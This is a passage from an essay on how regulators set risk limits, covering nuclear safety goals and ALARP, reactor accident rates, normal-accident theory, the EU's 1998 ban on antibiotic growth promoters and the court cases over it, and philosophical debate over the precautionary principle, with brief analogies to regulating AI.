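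The 1986 policy also contained something close to a zero target. The NRC said it aimed to give reasonable assurance that no American reactor would ever suffer severe core damage. If each of the country's roughly 100 reactors had a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage a year, there would be a 33% chance of at least one such accident in 40 years. A 95% chance of none over that period would require a risk of about one in 78,000 a year at each reactor, so the one-in-10,000 benchmark is far too lenient to provide the assurance the NRC aimed to give.

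### Tolerable and acceptable risk

The British scheme came out of a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, in Suffolk. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE published a document setting them out in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

HSE distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit but expect those in charge to keep reviewing it and reduce it where they can. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is.

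| Risk of death per year | HSE's conclusion | Comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a large group of workers should bear | Working in the riskiest jobs in mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Dying in a road accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public's risk from a new nuclear station | Dying at work in the safest industries |
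| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Being electrocuted at home |

HSE based these levels largely on risks that people already ran, which are a weak guide to the risks they would agree to. A roofer may take a dangerous job because no other is available, and nobody asked pedestrians to approve the number of road deaths. HSE recognised that people demand much lower risks when others impose them, which is partly why it set the limit for the public at a tenth of the limit for workers. It also said that Parliament and the public, not the regulator, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

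Above a risk of one in 10,000, a plant's owner must reduce the risk whatever the cost, even if that puts the owner out of business. Between one in 10,000 and one in a million, the owner must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed, and the Coal Board argued that shoring up all its roads would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may stop only when that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board had not shown this, so the miner's widow won.

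Suppose a safety measure would prevent one death on average, and the government values preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure if it cost £5 million, but under ALARP the owner might still have to pay for it. There is no fixed multiplier for how far costs must exceed benefits before the owner can refuse, but HSE has suggested that for risks to the public it might be two when the risk is low and up to ten when it is high. The £5 million measure would then be compulsory if the risk were near the limit of tolerability, but not if it were near the broadly acceptable level.

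The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over from HSE, ignores whether the owner can afford a measure. In most cases nobody does the full calculation, because an owner can usually satisfy the law by following established good practice. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* says that "good" does not mean "best", and that good practice is less helpful for new or unusual hazards. An AI developer under an ALARP duty would often face such hazards and have few established precautions to copy.

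ALARP combines a numerical limit with some of a zero target's pressure to keep improving. A precaution that was too expensive ten years ago may become compulsory once it is cheap, even at a plant that already meets the limit. HSE later extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, traces the three regions of risk back to the nuclear document.

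### What one in 10,000 means for 440 reactors

A limit for one reactor says little about the world's total risk until we multiply it by the number of reactors. If 440 reactors, roughly the number in the world, each had exactly a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage a year, then on average there would be

440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 accidents a year

or one about every 23 years. The chance of getting through 40 years without one would be only 17%. To raise that chance to 95%, each reactor's risk would have to be about one in 340,000 a year.

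The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at a rate of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two. There have been three well-known ones: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where three reactors melted down. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged reactor per 4,000.

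Three accidents are not strong evidence that the true rate exceeds one in 10,000. A rate that produced two accidents on average would produce three or more 32% of the time. But fuel also melted, on a smaller scale, at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Counting those makes six accidents, and the same average would produce six or more only 1.7% of the time. The conclusion therefore depends on which events are counted, as it does for AI incidents.

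Published estimates vary for the same reason. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012) counted four major meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. They rounded the rate down to one per 5,000 reactor-years and concluded that the world could expect a major accident every 10 to 20 years. But they counted the three Fukushima meltdowns separately, although one tsunami caused them all. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) ranked more than 200 incidents and accidents by cost. They found that costly events had become less frequent after Chernobyl, but still put the chance of another accident on the scale of Fukushima at 50% within 60 to 150 years.

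No reactor has melted down since 2011, which is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Even at Lelieveld and colleagues' rate, the chance of a gap this long was better than one in four. The United States has had no core-damage accident since Three Mile Island, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as one per 1,500 reactor-years.

### Why the calculations miss accidents

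The calculated and observed rates differ partly because the benchmark describes how safe a reactor should be, and many of the world's reactors were never shown to meet it. The Chernobyl reactor had serious design flaws and no Western-style containment building, so its explosion is poor evidence about the safety of an American plant.

But the calculations can also be wrong. Analysts list the ways an accident could start, estimate how often each safety system would fail, and add up the sequences that end in core damage. They can only include sequences they have thought of, and they can badly underestimate the risk if several safeguards share a weakness. Fukushima's original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, which its owner later raised to about 6. The wave that hit was about 14 metres high. It flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors, so multiplying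 the chances of each generator failing would have greatly underestimated the risk of losing them together.

Human error is harder to model than equipment failure. HSE thought that analysts could estimate the likelihood of ordinary slips reasonably well, but had too little data on operators who misunderstand what the plant is doing. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. At Chernobyl, operators disabled safety systems to run a test. Relying on informed judgement rather than measurement, HSE estimated that such human factors would raise the chance of a large release from a well-designed plant by less than a factor of ten.

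The results also depend on who calculates them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. Watts Bar's calculated accident risk was at first about 13 times Sequoyah's, but only twice as high after recalculation. The group also found that a backup shutdown system at some plants had been much less reliable in service than in the risk studies.

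The NRC's advisers conceded in 1987 that such risk analyses would always be incomplete. They still wanted the NRC to use them, because they thought its staff and the industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with them. This is a sensible defence of risk analysis as an aid to judgement, but it gives little support for citing the calculated total as proof that a plant is safe enough.

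### Are some accidents normal?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better calculations and better operators would never eliminate accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to recover.

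Three Mile Island was his main example. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve then stuck open. A light in the control room misled the operators into thinking it had closed, when the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Together, these individually unremarkable faults melted about half the core.

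Perrow thought the usual remedies could make matters worse. An extra safety device adds connections that can fail in unexpected ways. Operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but they must follow central instructions exactly when it is tightly coupled, and he doubted that one organisation could do both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but tolerate and improve systems such as air travel and chemical plants.

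Perrow used "normal" to mean built into the system, not frequent. Under his theory, p, the chance of an accident per use, cannot reach zero, but the theory does not specify how large p is. A normal accident could happen once in ten years or once in ten thousand, and a regulator would treat those cases very differently.

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's pessimism. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at an electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. They found leaders who put safety first, staff who checked one another's work, and constant training. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The organisations centralised routine work but let the people closest to a problem take over when the pace rose, a combination Perrow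 had thought very difficult.

This work on high-reliability organisations shows that some people run dangerous systems very well, but not that their methods prevent every catastrophe. The researchers chose organisations with good records and watched them for a few years, which is much too short to measure the rate of rare disasters. Like the survey of companies by Zwetsloot and colleagues, the research had no comparison group with the same practices but worse results.

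Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal, which had never caused an accidental nuclear war and so looked like a success for the high-reliability school. He then searched the archives for near misses.

One false alarm came during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At another airfield, in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

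Another case supported Perrow's warning about safety devices. The air force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications failed, the crew could check whether the base still existed. In January 1968 the bomber crashed nearby, carrying four hydrogen bombs. If one had produced a nuclear explosion that destroyed the base, commanders would have lost the radar and the aircraft together, as they would in a Soviet attack.

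Sagan had expected high-reliability theory to do better, but he concluded that Perrow's theory explained these events more convincingly. He also found that military organisations often played down near misses instead of learning from them. La Porte could reply that people or safeguards caught every error before it led to war. Both theories allow for near misses without a catastrophe, so Sagan's test can't settle which is right. It does show that, despite the clean record, the danger was far greater than outsiders knew, and that some of the safety came from luck.

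Three Mile Island only partly supports Perrow's argument, because that accident was probably avoidable even if accidents in general are not. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake before recovering. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but the warning didn't reach Three Mile Island's operators in time. After the accident, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to share such lessons between plants.

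### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between many small accidents and one enormous one. Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million annual chance of death from a technology. It might kill one of them a year in separate accidents, or it might kill all of them in a single accident once in a million years. The risk to each person and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases.

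Many regulators require larger accidents to be less likely, and some require the odds to fall faster than the death toll rises. Under Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites, an accident that kills ten or more people should have an annual chance below one in 100,000. For 100 or more deaths, the limit is one in 10 million, which is a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths. The NRC's advisers proposed a milder weighting in 1980, raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident with 1,000 early deaths would then count as much as about 4,000 accidents with one early death each. The final American goals left this weighting out.

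A death is no worse for the victim when others die in the same accident, and a government that spends more to prevent large accidents may save fewer lives in total, which was Elvik's complaint about zero targets on the roads. HSE gave a better reason than dread for giving large accidents extra weight. It argued that a disaster also destroys property, disrupts the economy and shakes trust in the authorities, so the number of deaths understates the harm.

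Nobody died promptly from radiation at Fukushima, so the accident looks mild by the NRC's first limit, which covers prompt deaths. But more than 150,000 people left their homes, and officials have attributed over 2,000 deaths to the hardships of displacement. The NRC's limits do not count lost land or the deaths an evacuation can cause. Very large accidents also leave less chance to recover and learn, and estimates of their likelihood are the least reliable, which is another reason to leave a wide margin.

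HSE compared the risk of nuclear accidents with the risk of other disasters. After safety improvements, the chemical and oil sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, had about a one-in-5,000 annual chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. HSE calculated that 20 to 50 modern reactors would together have a similar chance of an accident that killed hundreds of people. From such comparisons, it concluded that society would tolerate at most a one-in-1,000 annual chance of a major accident, and that society should demand a lower risk where it had a choice, as it does with nuclear power.

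HSE knew that the combined risk from all reactors mattered more than the risk from any one. But companies propose stations one at a time, and nobody could say how many the country would eventually have, so HSE applied the limit to each plant. Designers now calculate the risk per plant too. EDF Energy's *Level 3 PSA*, a risk assessment of the reactor design under construction at Hinkley Point in Somerset, estimates the yearly frequency of accidents that could kill more than 100 people, either immediately or later. With a limit on each AI model, the total risk would likewise grow with every new model that met it.

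### The push for looser rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider how it regulates radiation and to finish revising its rules by November 2026. The order criticised the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at the smallest doses. It also criticised the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP for radiation exposure. By January 2026 the Department of Energy had dropped ALARA from its own rules.

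Britain has moved in the same direction more cautiously. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton blamed excessive caution for part of the high cost of British reactors and called for a more proportionate use of ALARP. The government accepted its recommendations in principle. In its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR keeps ALARP but tells inspectors to seek an overall balance of safety instead of applying every principle rigidly. ONR also lets a developer repeating an approved design reuse most of the earlier ALARP arguments if the risks are low.

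Reformers have a good argument that waiting for near-perfect reactor safety can lead to more deaths when the existing alternative is deadly, as with driverless cars. In 1980 the NRC's advisers estimated that pollution from a coal plant generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours, about a year's output from a large reactor, would kill between 10 and 200 people. Their goal for a nuclear plant was fewer than two cancer deaths for the same output. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity. The argument is weaker where wind or solar power would replace the reactor.

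Critics of the changes reply that the evidence does not support the idea of a safe dose. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of radiation, with no sign that the effect disappeared at low doses. Other scientists doubt that such studies can separate small effects of radiation from those of smoking and other habits.

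The legal limit alone would also protect workers much less than current practice does. American workers may receive up to 50 millisieverts a year, whereas HSE reported in 1992 that British power station workers usually averaged less than 2. By Richardson and colleagues' estimate, 20 years at 2 millisieverts a year would raise the death rate from solid cancers by about 2%, and 20 years at the American limit by about 52%. Few workers would come near the limit even without ALARA, but employers would have less legal reason to keep them well below it.

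ALARP already allows owners to refuse a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate, and HSE's scheme requires no further spending on negligible risks. If inspectors demand such spending anyway, regulators can correct them without changing the principle. It is also hard to tell how much money looser rules would save. EDF, the French company building Hinkley Point C, says that British requirements led to 7,000 design changes and 25% more concrete, but those figures do not show how many of the changes came from ALARP. Delays, inexperienced suppliers and the cost of borrowing also make reactors expensive, and a higher radiation limit would do little about them.

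## Antibiotics in animal feed: what the precautionary principle requires

In December 1998, European governments banned four antibiotics from animal feed because they suspected that the drugs were breeding bacteria that doctors would be unable to treat. Nuclear regulators could compare a plant's risk with a limit because engineers had calculated that risk, however roughly, but nobody could say how many patients would suffer from the use of these antibiotics, or whether any would. The governments relied on the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against a possible serious harm before science has established it. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the drugs, took them to court and accused them of pursuing "zero risk".

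### The ban of 1998

For many years farmers added small doses of antibiotics to feed because this made animals grow faster on less food. A low dose kills bacteria sensitive to the drug and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Resistant bacteria can reach people through food, and they can pass their resistance genes to other bacteria. In 1997 and 1998 the World Health Organization and other bodies recommended ending the practice, immediately or gradually, according to a court press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

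Pfizer's drug, virginiamycin, is a streptogramin. Bacteria that resist it may also resist the streptogramins used in human medicine. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in early 1998, and *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes how limited the evidence was at the time. Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins, so Denmark's own veterinary laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat to public health, but it worried about losing drugs that doctors might need later.

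The European Union (EU) scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish evidence in July 1998 and found that it did not justify the ban. The committee sympathised with Denmark's concern, but said that nobody could make a full risk assessment without measuring how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats as evidence of such a transfer, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

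The Council of the EU, in which national ministers vote on laws, banned virginiamycin anyway, along with bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate. All four were either used in human medicine or related to drugs that were. The Council still allowed four other antibiotics as growth promoters, and described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research.

### What the court decided

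Pfizer sued, as did Alpharma, the largest European supplier of bacitracin zinc. In 1999 judges refused to suspend the ban while the cases went on. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, they reasoned that nobody could rule out a transfer of resistance to human medicine and that the consequences would be very serious. In September 2002 the EU's lower court dismissed both cases.

The judges held that officials don't have to wait for proof of harm, since precaution would then have no purpose. But officials may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of a risk, even if they don't prove it.

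In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) and the Pfizer judgment, issued the same day, the Court of First Instance agreed with the companies that zero risk could not be the test, but found that the Council had not used it. The court reasoned that nobody can prove scientifically that an antibiotic in feed poses no risk now and never will. If officials could ban any additive that lacked such proof, they could ban every additive, and the approval procedure would be pointless.

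Officials must instead decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society, then judge whether the evidence suggests that a product exceeds it. The judges called this level a "critical probability threshold" but did not require the Council to put a number on it, and the Council never did. That makes the threshold hard to challenge, because a company can't easily show that officials misapplied a limit they have not stated.

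Pfizer also argued that the harm would be small even if resistance spread, because doctors rarely used streptogramins, newer antibiotics could replace them, and the infections in question mostly struck people with weak immune systems. The judges replied that doctors benefit from having several antibiotics available, and that protecting especially vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim. They also gave weight to the claim that resistance is "virtually irreversible". Under the judgment, officials may therefore act on a lower probability when the harm would be severe or lasting.

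The Council had overruled its own scientific committee, and the judges allowed this too. They reasoned that the committee's members do not answer to voters, and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Officials who reject the committee's advice must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. Segnana agrees with this division of labour because whether society should accept an uncertain risk is not a scientific question.

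In practice, the court applied its evidence rule leniently. It found that the committee's brief dismissal of the rat study was not a proper scientific opinion, but let the Council rely on the study because officials knew enough to interpret it. Nobody had asked the committee for an opinion on bacitracin zinc, but the judges accepted evidence about related antibiotics instead. The judges would overturn the Council's reading of the science only for a manifest error. A government that has some respectable evidence and explains its reasoning is therefore likely to win such a case.

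### What happened to resistance

Denmark had been monitoring bacteria in farm animals since 1995, so researchers could see what happened when farmers stopped using the drugs. Aarestrup and colleagues (2001) tested *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium that can cause serious infections in hospital patients. In broiler chickens, the share of samples resistant to virginiamycin rose from 27% in 1995 to 66% in 1997, as farmers used more of the drug. By 2000, two years after Denmark's ban, the share had fallen to 34%.

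In 1995 Denmark banned avoparcin, a growth promoter closely related to vancomycin, an important hospital antibiotic. Resistance to avoparcin in broilers fell from 73% to 6% in five years. In pigs it stayed at about 20% until farmers also cut their use of tylosin, another growth promoter, and then fell to 6%. The genes for resistance to the two drugs were linked, so tylosin had been preserving resistance to both, which a regulator assessing avoparcin alone would have missed.

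These results support the Council's belief that growth promoters were breeding resistance in animals. They also suggest that the resistance was more reversible than the judges said, although a third of the broiler samples were still resistant to virginiamycin in 2000.

It is much less clear how many patients benefited. In Germany, the share of healthy people carrying vancomycin-resistant enterococci fell from 12% in 1994 to 3% in 1997, after the country stopped using avoparcin. But these bacteria also spread within hospitals, where doctors' use of antibiotics favours them. Across Europe, the share of *E. faecium* bloodstream infections that resisted vancomycin rose from about 12% in 2016 to 17% in 2020, long after farmers had stopped using avoparcin. Streptogramins never became a major treatment, partly because doctors soon had linezolid, a drug from a different class. The harm Denmark feared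 from virginiamycin might therefore have been small even without a ban.

An incident count would not show whether antibiotics in animal feed are safe. When an antibiotic fails, a doctor can rarely trace the resistance to a particular farm, so feed additives could contribute to many deaths without a single recorded incident. The rule of three applies only if failures are noticed when they occur, and deaths linked to feed additives would usually not be recognized as such.

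The ban cost farmers little. A World Health Organization panel reported in 2003 that ending growth promoters had raised the cost of producing a Danish pig by about 1%, with no net cost for poultry. Danish farmers' total use of antibiotics fell by 54%, from 206 tonnes in 1994 to 94 tonnes in 2001. But vets had to treat more piglets for diarrhoea. In the Netherlands, greater use of antibiotics to treat animals offset much of the reduction from ending growth promoters until 2009, when the government set targets for cutting use.

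The EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006 and restricted the routine use of antibiotics in healthy animals from 2022. Sales of veterinary antibiotics in 25 European countries fell by 53% between 2011 and 2022. Growth promoters were already illegal when this decline began, so it reflects later controls on using antibiotics to treat and prevent disease.

### Zero risk in EU guidance and trade law

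Between the ban and the judgment, the European Commission set out its understanding of precaution in the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), much of which the court later endorsed. In a press release, the Commission described the principle as a basis for action when science cannot give a clear answer, and denied that it meant accepting zero risk as a standard.

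emfs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle* reproduces the guidance's conditions for precautionary measures. A measure should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with similar measures. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, review the measure as new data arrive, and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. A total ban can meet these conditions, but officials should not automatically respond to uncertainty with one.

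Trade law leaves more room for a zero target. In *Australia* (1998), the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled on Australia's ban on uncooked Canadian salmon. The ban dated from 1975 and was meant to protect Australian fish from disease. According to an expert who advised on the case, a 1995 draft of a government study treated the risk as negligible. The final version, in 1996, gave more weight to what was unknown and recommended keeping the ban.

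Canada won. The Appellate Body ruled that Australia had to evaluate how likely each disease was to enter and spread, and how far each possible safeguard would reduce that likelihood. Australia could do this in words instead of numbers. The risk did not have to exceed a minimum size, but it had to be "ascertainable", and theoretical uncertainty was not enough. Australia's report contained too many vague statements that something might happen.

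The ruling added that a country may still choose "zero risk" as its level of protection. The WTO judges required evidence that a risk exists, but treated how much of it a country accepts as a political choice. A country with a zero target could ban imported salmon if a study found a one-in-a-million annual chance that the fish would bring in a disease, but it could not ban them without such a study.

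The EU court agreed with the WTO judges that evidence was needed, but not about the choice of target. It ruled that EU institutions must aim for a high level of health protection but may not base decisions on zero risk. The rulings differ partly because the WTO judges were deciding how far other countries could interfere with Australia's choice, while the EU court was reviewing how the EU's own institutions used their power.

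A zero target is also hard to apply consistently. Australia allowed imports of frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which could also carry disease. The WTO judges found that Australia had no good reason for treating salmon so much more strictly. A country that claims to tolerate no risk from one product must be able to explain the risks it accepts from similar ones. Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import rules, and a later panel upheld all but one provision, according to Taylor.

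### The parts of a precautionary principle

People who disagree about the precautionary principle are often discussing different rules. In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson proposed that every version has the same three parts (explained in Turner and Hartzell, 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*). The damage condition specifies the harm feared. The knowledge condition specifies how much evidence must link an activity to that harm. The remedy specifies what people should do when both conditions are met.

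The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures to protect the environment. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote another version at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if some causes and effects are "not fully established scientifically".

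*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a stricter version of the principle from recent philosophy, which requires phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way it could lead to catastrophe. Manson also described an extreme "catastrophe principle", which he then criticised.

| Version | Harm feared | Evidence needed | Remedy |
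|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full certainty | Cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, without established cause and effect | Unspecified precautions |
| EU court | Harm to health above an unacceptable level | Adequate scientific support, without proof | Proportionate measures, including a ban |
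| Plausible mechanism | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible route to it | Phase out or significantly restrict |
| Catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | Mere possibility | Whatever would avert it |

The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing. A government can comply with it and still do nothing for another reason, such as cost. Turner and Hartzell note that someone who takes no precautions but never mentions scientific uncertainty is "in perfect conformity" with it. The principle was still worth stating in 1992, when opponents of limits on greenhouse gases were arguing that governments should wait for more science.

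The Wingspread statement creates a duty to act but leaves all three of Manson's parts vague. A precaution could mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its extent, or preparing to repair it afterwards. Only abstaining guarantees that the activity will cause no harm. Turner and Hartzell tried to make the statement more precise and concluded that it became less plausible each time. The rule covers almost everything people do if any hint of harm counts as a threat, but if a threat requires good evidence, the rule no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for.

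### Who has to prove what

The Wingspread Statement added that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. Whether this amounts to a demand for zero risk depends on what the proponent has to prove.

Suppose a company must show with 95% confidence that its product harms fewer than one user in 1,000. By the rule of three, a trial with 3,000 users and no harm would be enough. For a limit of one in a million, the trial would need 3 million users. No trial could be large enough to prove that the risk is zero. Moving the burden of proof to the company therefore leads to a ban only if the standard is absolute safety or a limit too low to test feasibly.

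EU law already places the burden of proof on companies for some products. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. When officials act on precaution, they may also require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but they must decide case by case and can't extend the requirement to all products.

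The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because whoever bears it loses if the question stays open. In 1998 nobody could measure how much resistance passed from livestock to people. If Denmark had needed to prove harm, farmers could have kept using virginiamycin as long as nobody did the research, and Pfizer would have had little reason to fund it. Putting the burden on the producer, which has the most money at stake, gives it a reason to do that research. It also gives the producer a reason to publish studies that favor its product, so regulators still need their own scientists.

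### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* and other work that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance.

1. A strong precautionary principle forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, unless someone has shown it to be safe.
2. Banning a product is a course of action, and so is leaving it on the market.
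3. In most real disputes, either course might cause serious harm, and nobody can show that it won't.
4. So the principle forbids both.

The argument applies well to antibiotics in feed. Leaving virginiamycin on the market might have deprived patients of a useful drug. But low doses also prevented some animal diseases, so a ban might have led vets to prescribe more antibiotics as treatment, including drugs that are more important in human medicine. The Dutch experience shows this worry was realistic. Nuclear power raises the same problem if closing reactors means burning more coal.

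Sunstein thinks the principle seems to guide people because they notice only some of the risks. They tend to fear new technologies more than familiar ones, and to assume that whatever is natural is safe. Whether precaution seems to require a ban or forbid one depends on whether someone thinks only about resistant bacteria or only about sick piglets.

Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle is similar. He compares the principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the mere possibility of eternal punishment outweighs anything they would lose by believing. But a god might also punish people who believe for that reason. Likewise, if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, it is also enough to forbid any precaution that might itself cause a catastrophe.

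Both objections depend on a low standard of evidence. If the standard is higher, the third premise often fails, because the evidence of serious harm may be much better on one side. The objection also has little force against the Rio Declaration, and Sunstein himself accepts that weak versions of the principle are sensible. He has proposed his own rule for catastrophic risks that nobody can assign probabilities to.

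The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the objection by requiring precautions to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the consistent precaution with the lowest costs.

Suppose officials adopt a rule to stop any farming practice that scientific evidence suggests could make an important medicine useless. The evidence on virginiamycin triggers this rule, but officials must then check whether a ban would trigger it too. If there is equally good evidence that vets would respond by overusing another important drug, a ban alone fails the consistency test. Officials could instead combine the ban with limits on prescribing. Denmark did something like this in the mid-1990s, when it restricted the profits that vets could make from selling medicines.

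Steel's requirement prevents paralysis as long as at least one option passes the test, but officials can still choose which harm to consider and how much evidence to require. An official who wants a ban could set a standard of evidence that the case against the product meets and the case against the ban doesn't. The test would exclude a rule that contradicts itself, but not necessarily one designed to produce a particular result.

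### Is the principle incoherent?

Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006. He tried to prove that no precautionary principle can serve as a rule for choosing between actions, because even a very weak version contradicts other reasonable rules of choice. Boyer-Kassem sets out the proof's four assumptions:

- **Precaution.** If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the act that is less likely to do so, provided that the difference is large enough and the risks are not negligible.
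- **The Archimedean condition.** If an act's ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in its chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for this.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- **Total order.** Any two acts can be compared, and the resulting preferences never run in a circle.

"Fatal" here means any outcome bad enough to call for precaution. A simplified case with invented numbers shows where the conflict comes from.

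| | Good ordinary outcome | Poor ordinary outcome | Fatal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Act B | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Act B is less likely to be fatal, but its ordinary outcomes are worse. By the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the fatal risk would exactly balance this loss. Suppose the reduction shown here, from 20% to 10%, does so, making the two acts equally good. Under the precautionary assumption, however, we should prefer B because its fatal risk is so much lower. B can't be both better than A and exactly as good. Peterson concluded that we should give up the precautionary assumption.

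Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects his assumptions. One of his objections is that Peterson's framework requires people to know all the possible outcomes in advance. Precaution may matter most when some outcomes are unknown. For example, nobody who approved the chemicals that later damaged the ozone layer had listed ozone loss as a possible outcome.

He also argues that Peterson's rule is a poor version of the precautionary principle, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose one act has a single fatal outcome with a 5% chance, while another has ten different fatal outcomes with a 3% chance each. If a difference of two percentage points is large enough to matter, Peterson's rule favours the second act, which no cautious person would choose because its total chance of a fatal outcome is 30%.

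The central disagreement is over the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof. It requires an exact exchange rate between ordinary benefits and outcomes such as mass deaths or the extinction of a species. Boyer-Kassem replies that this assumes away what believers in precaution claim, which is that some such outcomes are bad in a way that ordinary benefits cannot offset.

Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could answer every objection, but Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by the objections. Stewart (2024), in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, reports that philosophers still disagree about how much the proof shows.

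Boyer-Kassem's reply saves the principle from contradiction, but without any exchange rate, no benefit, however large, could justify a real increase in the chance of a catastrophe. Few people follow that rule in practice. Governments, for example, allow chemical plants near towns, as at Canvey Island, despite a real chance of disaster. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved further results showing how hard it is to make the principle consistent with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Boyer-Kassem, in *Comment*, disputes how widely those results apply.

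### Which versions require zero

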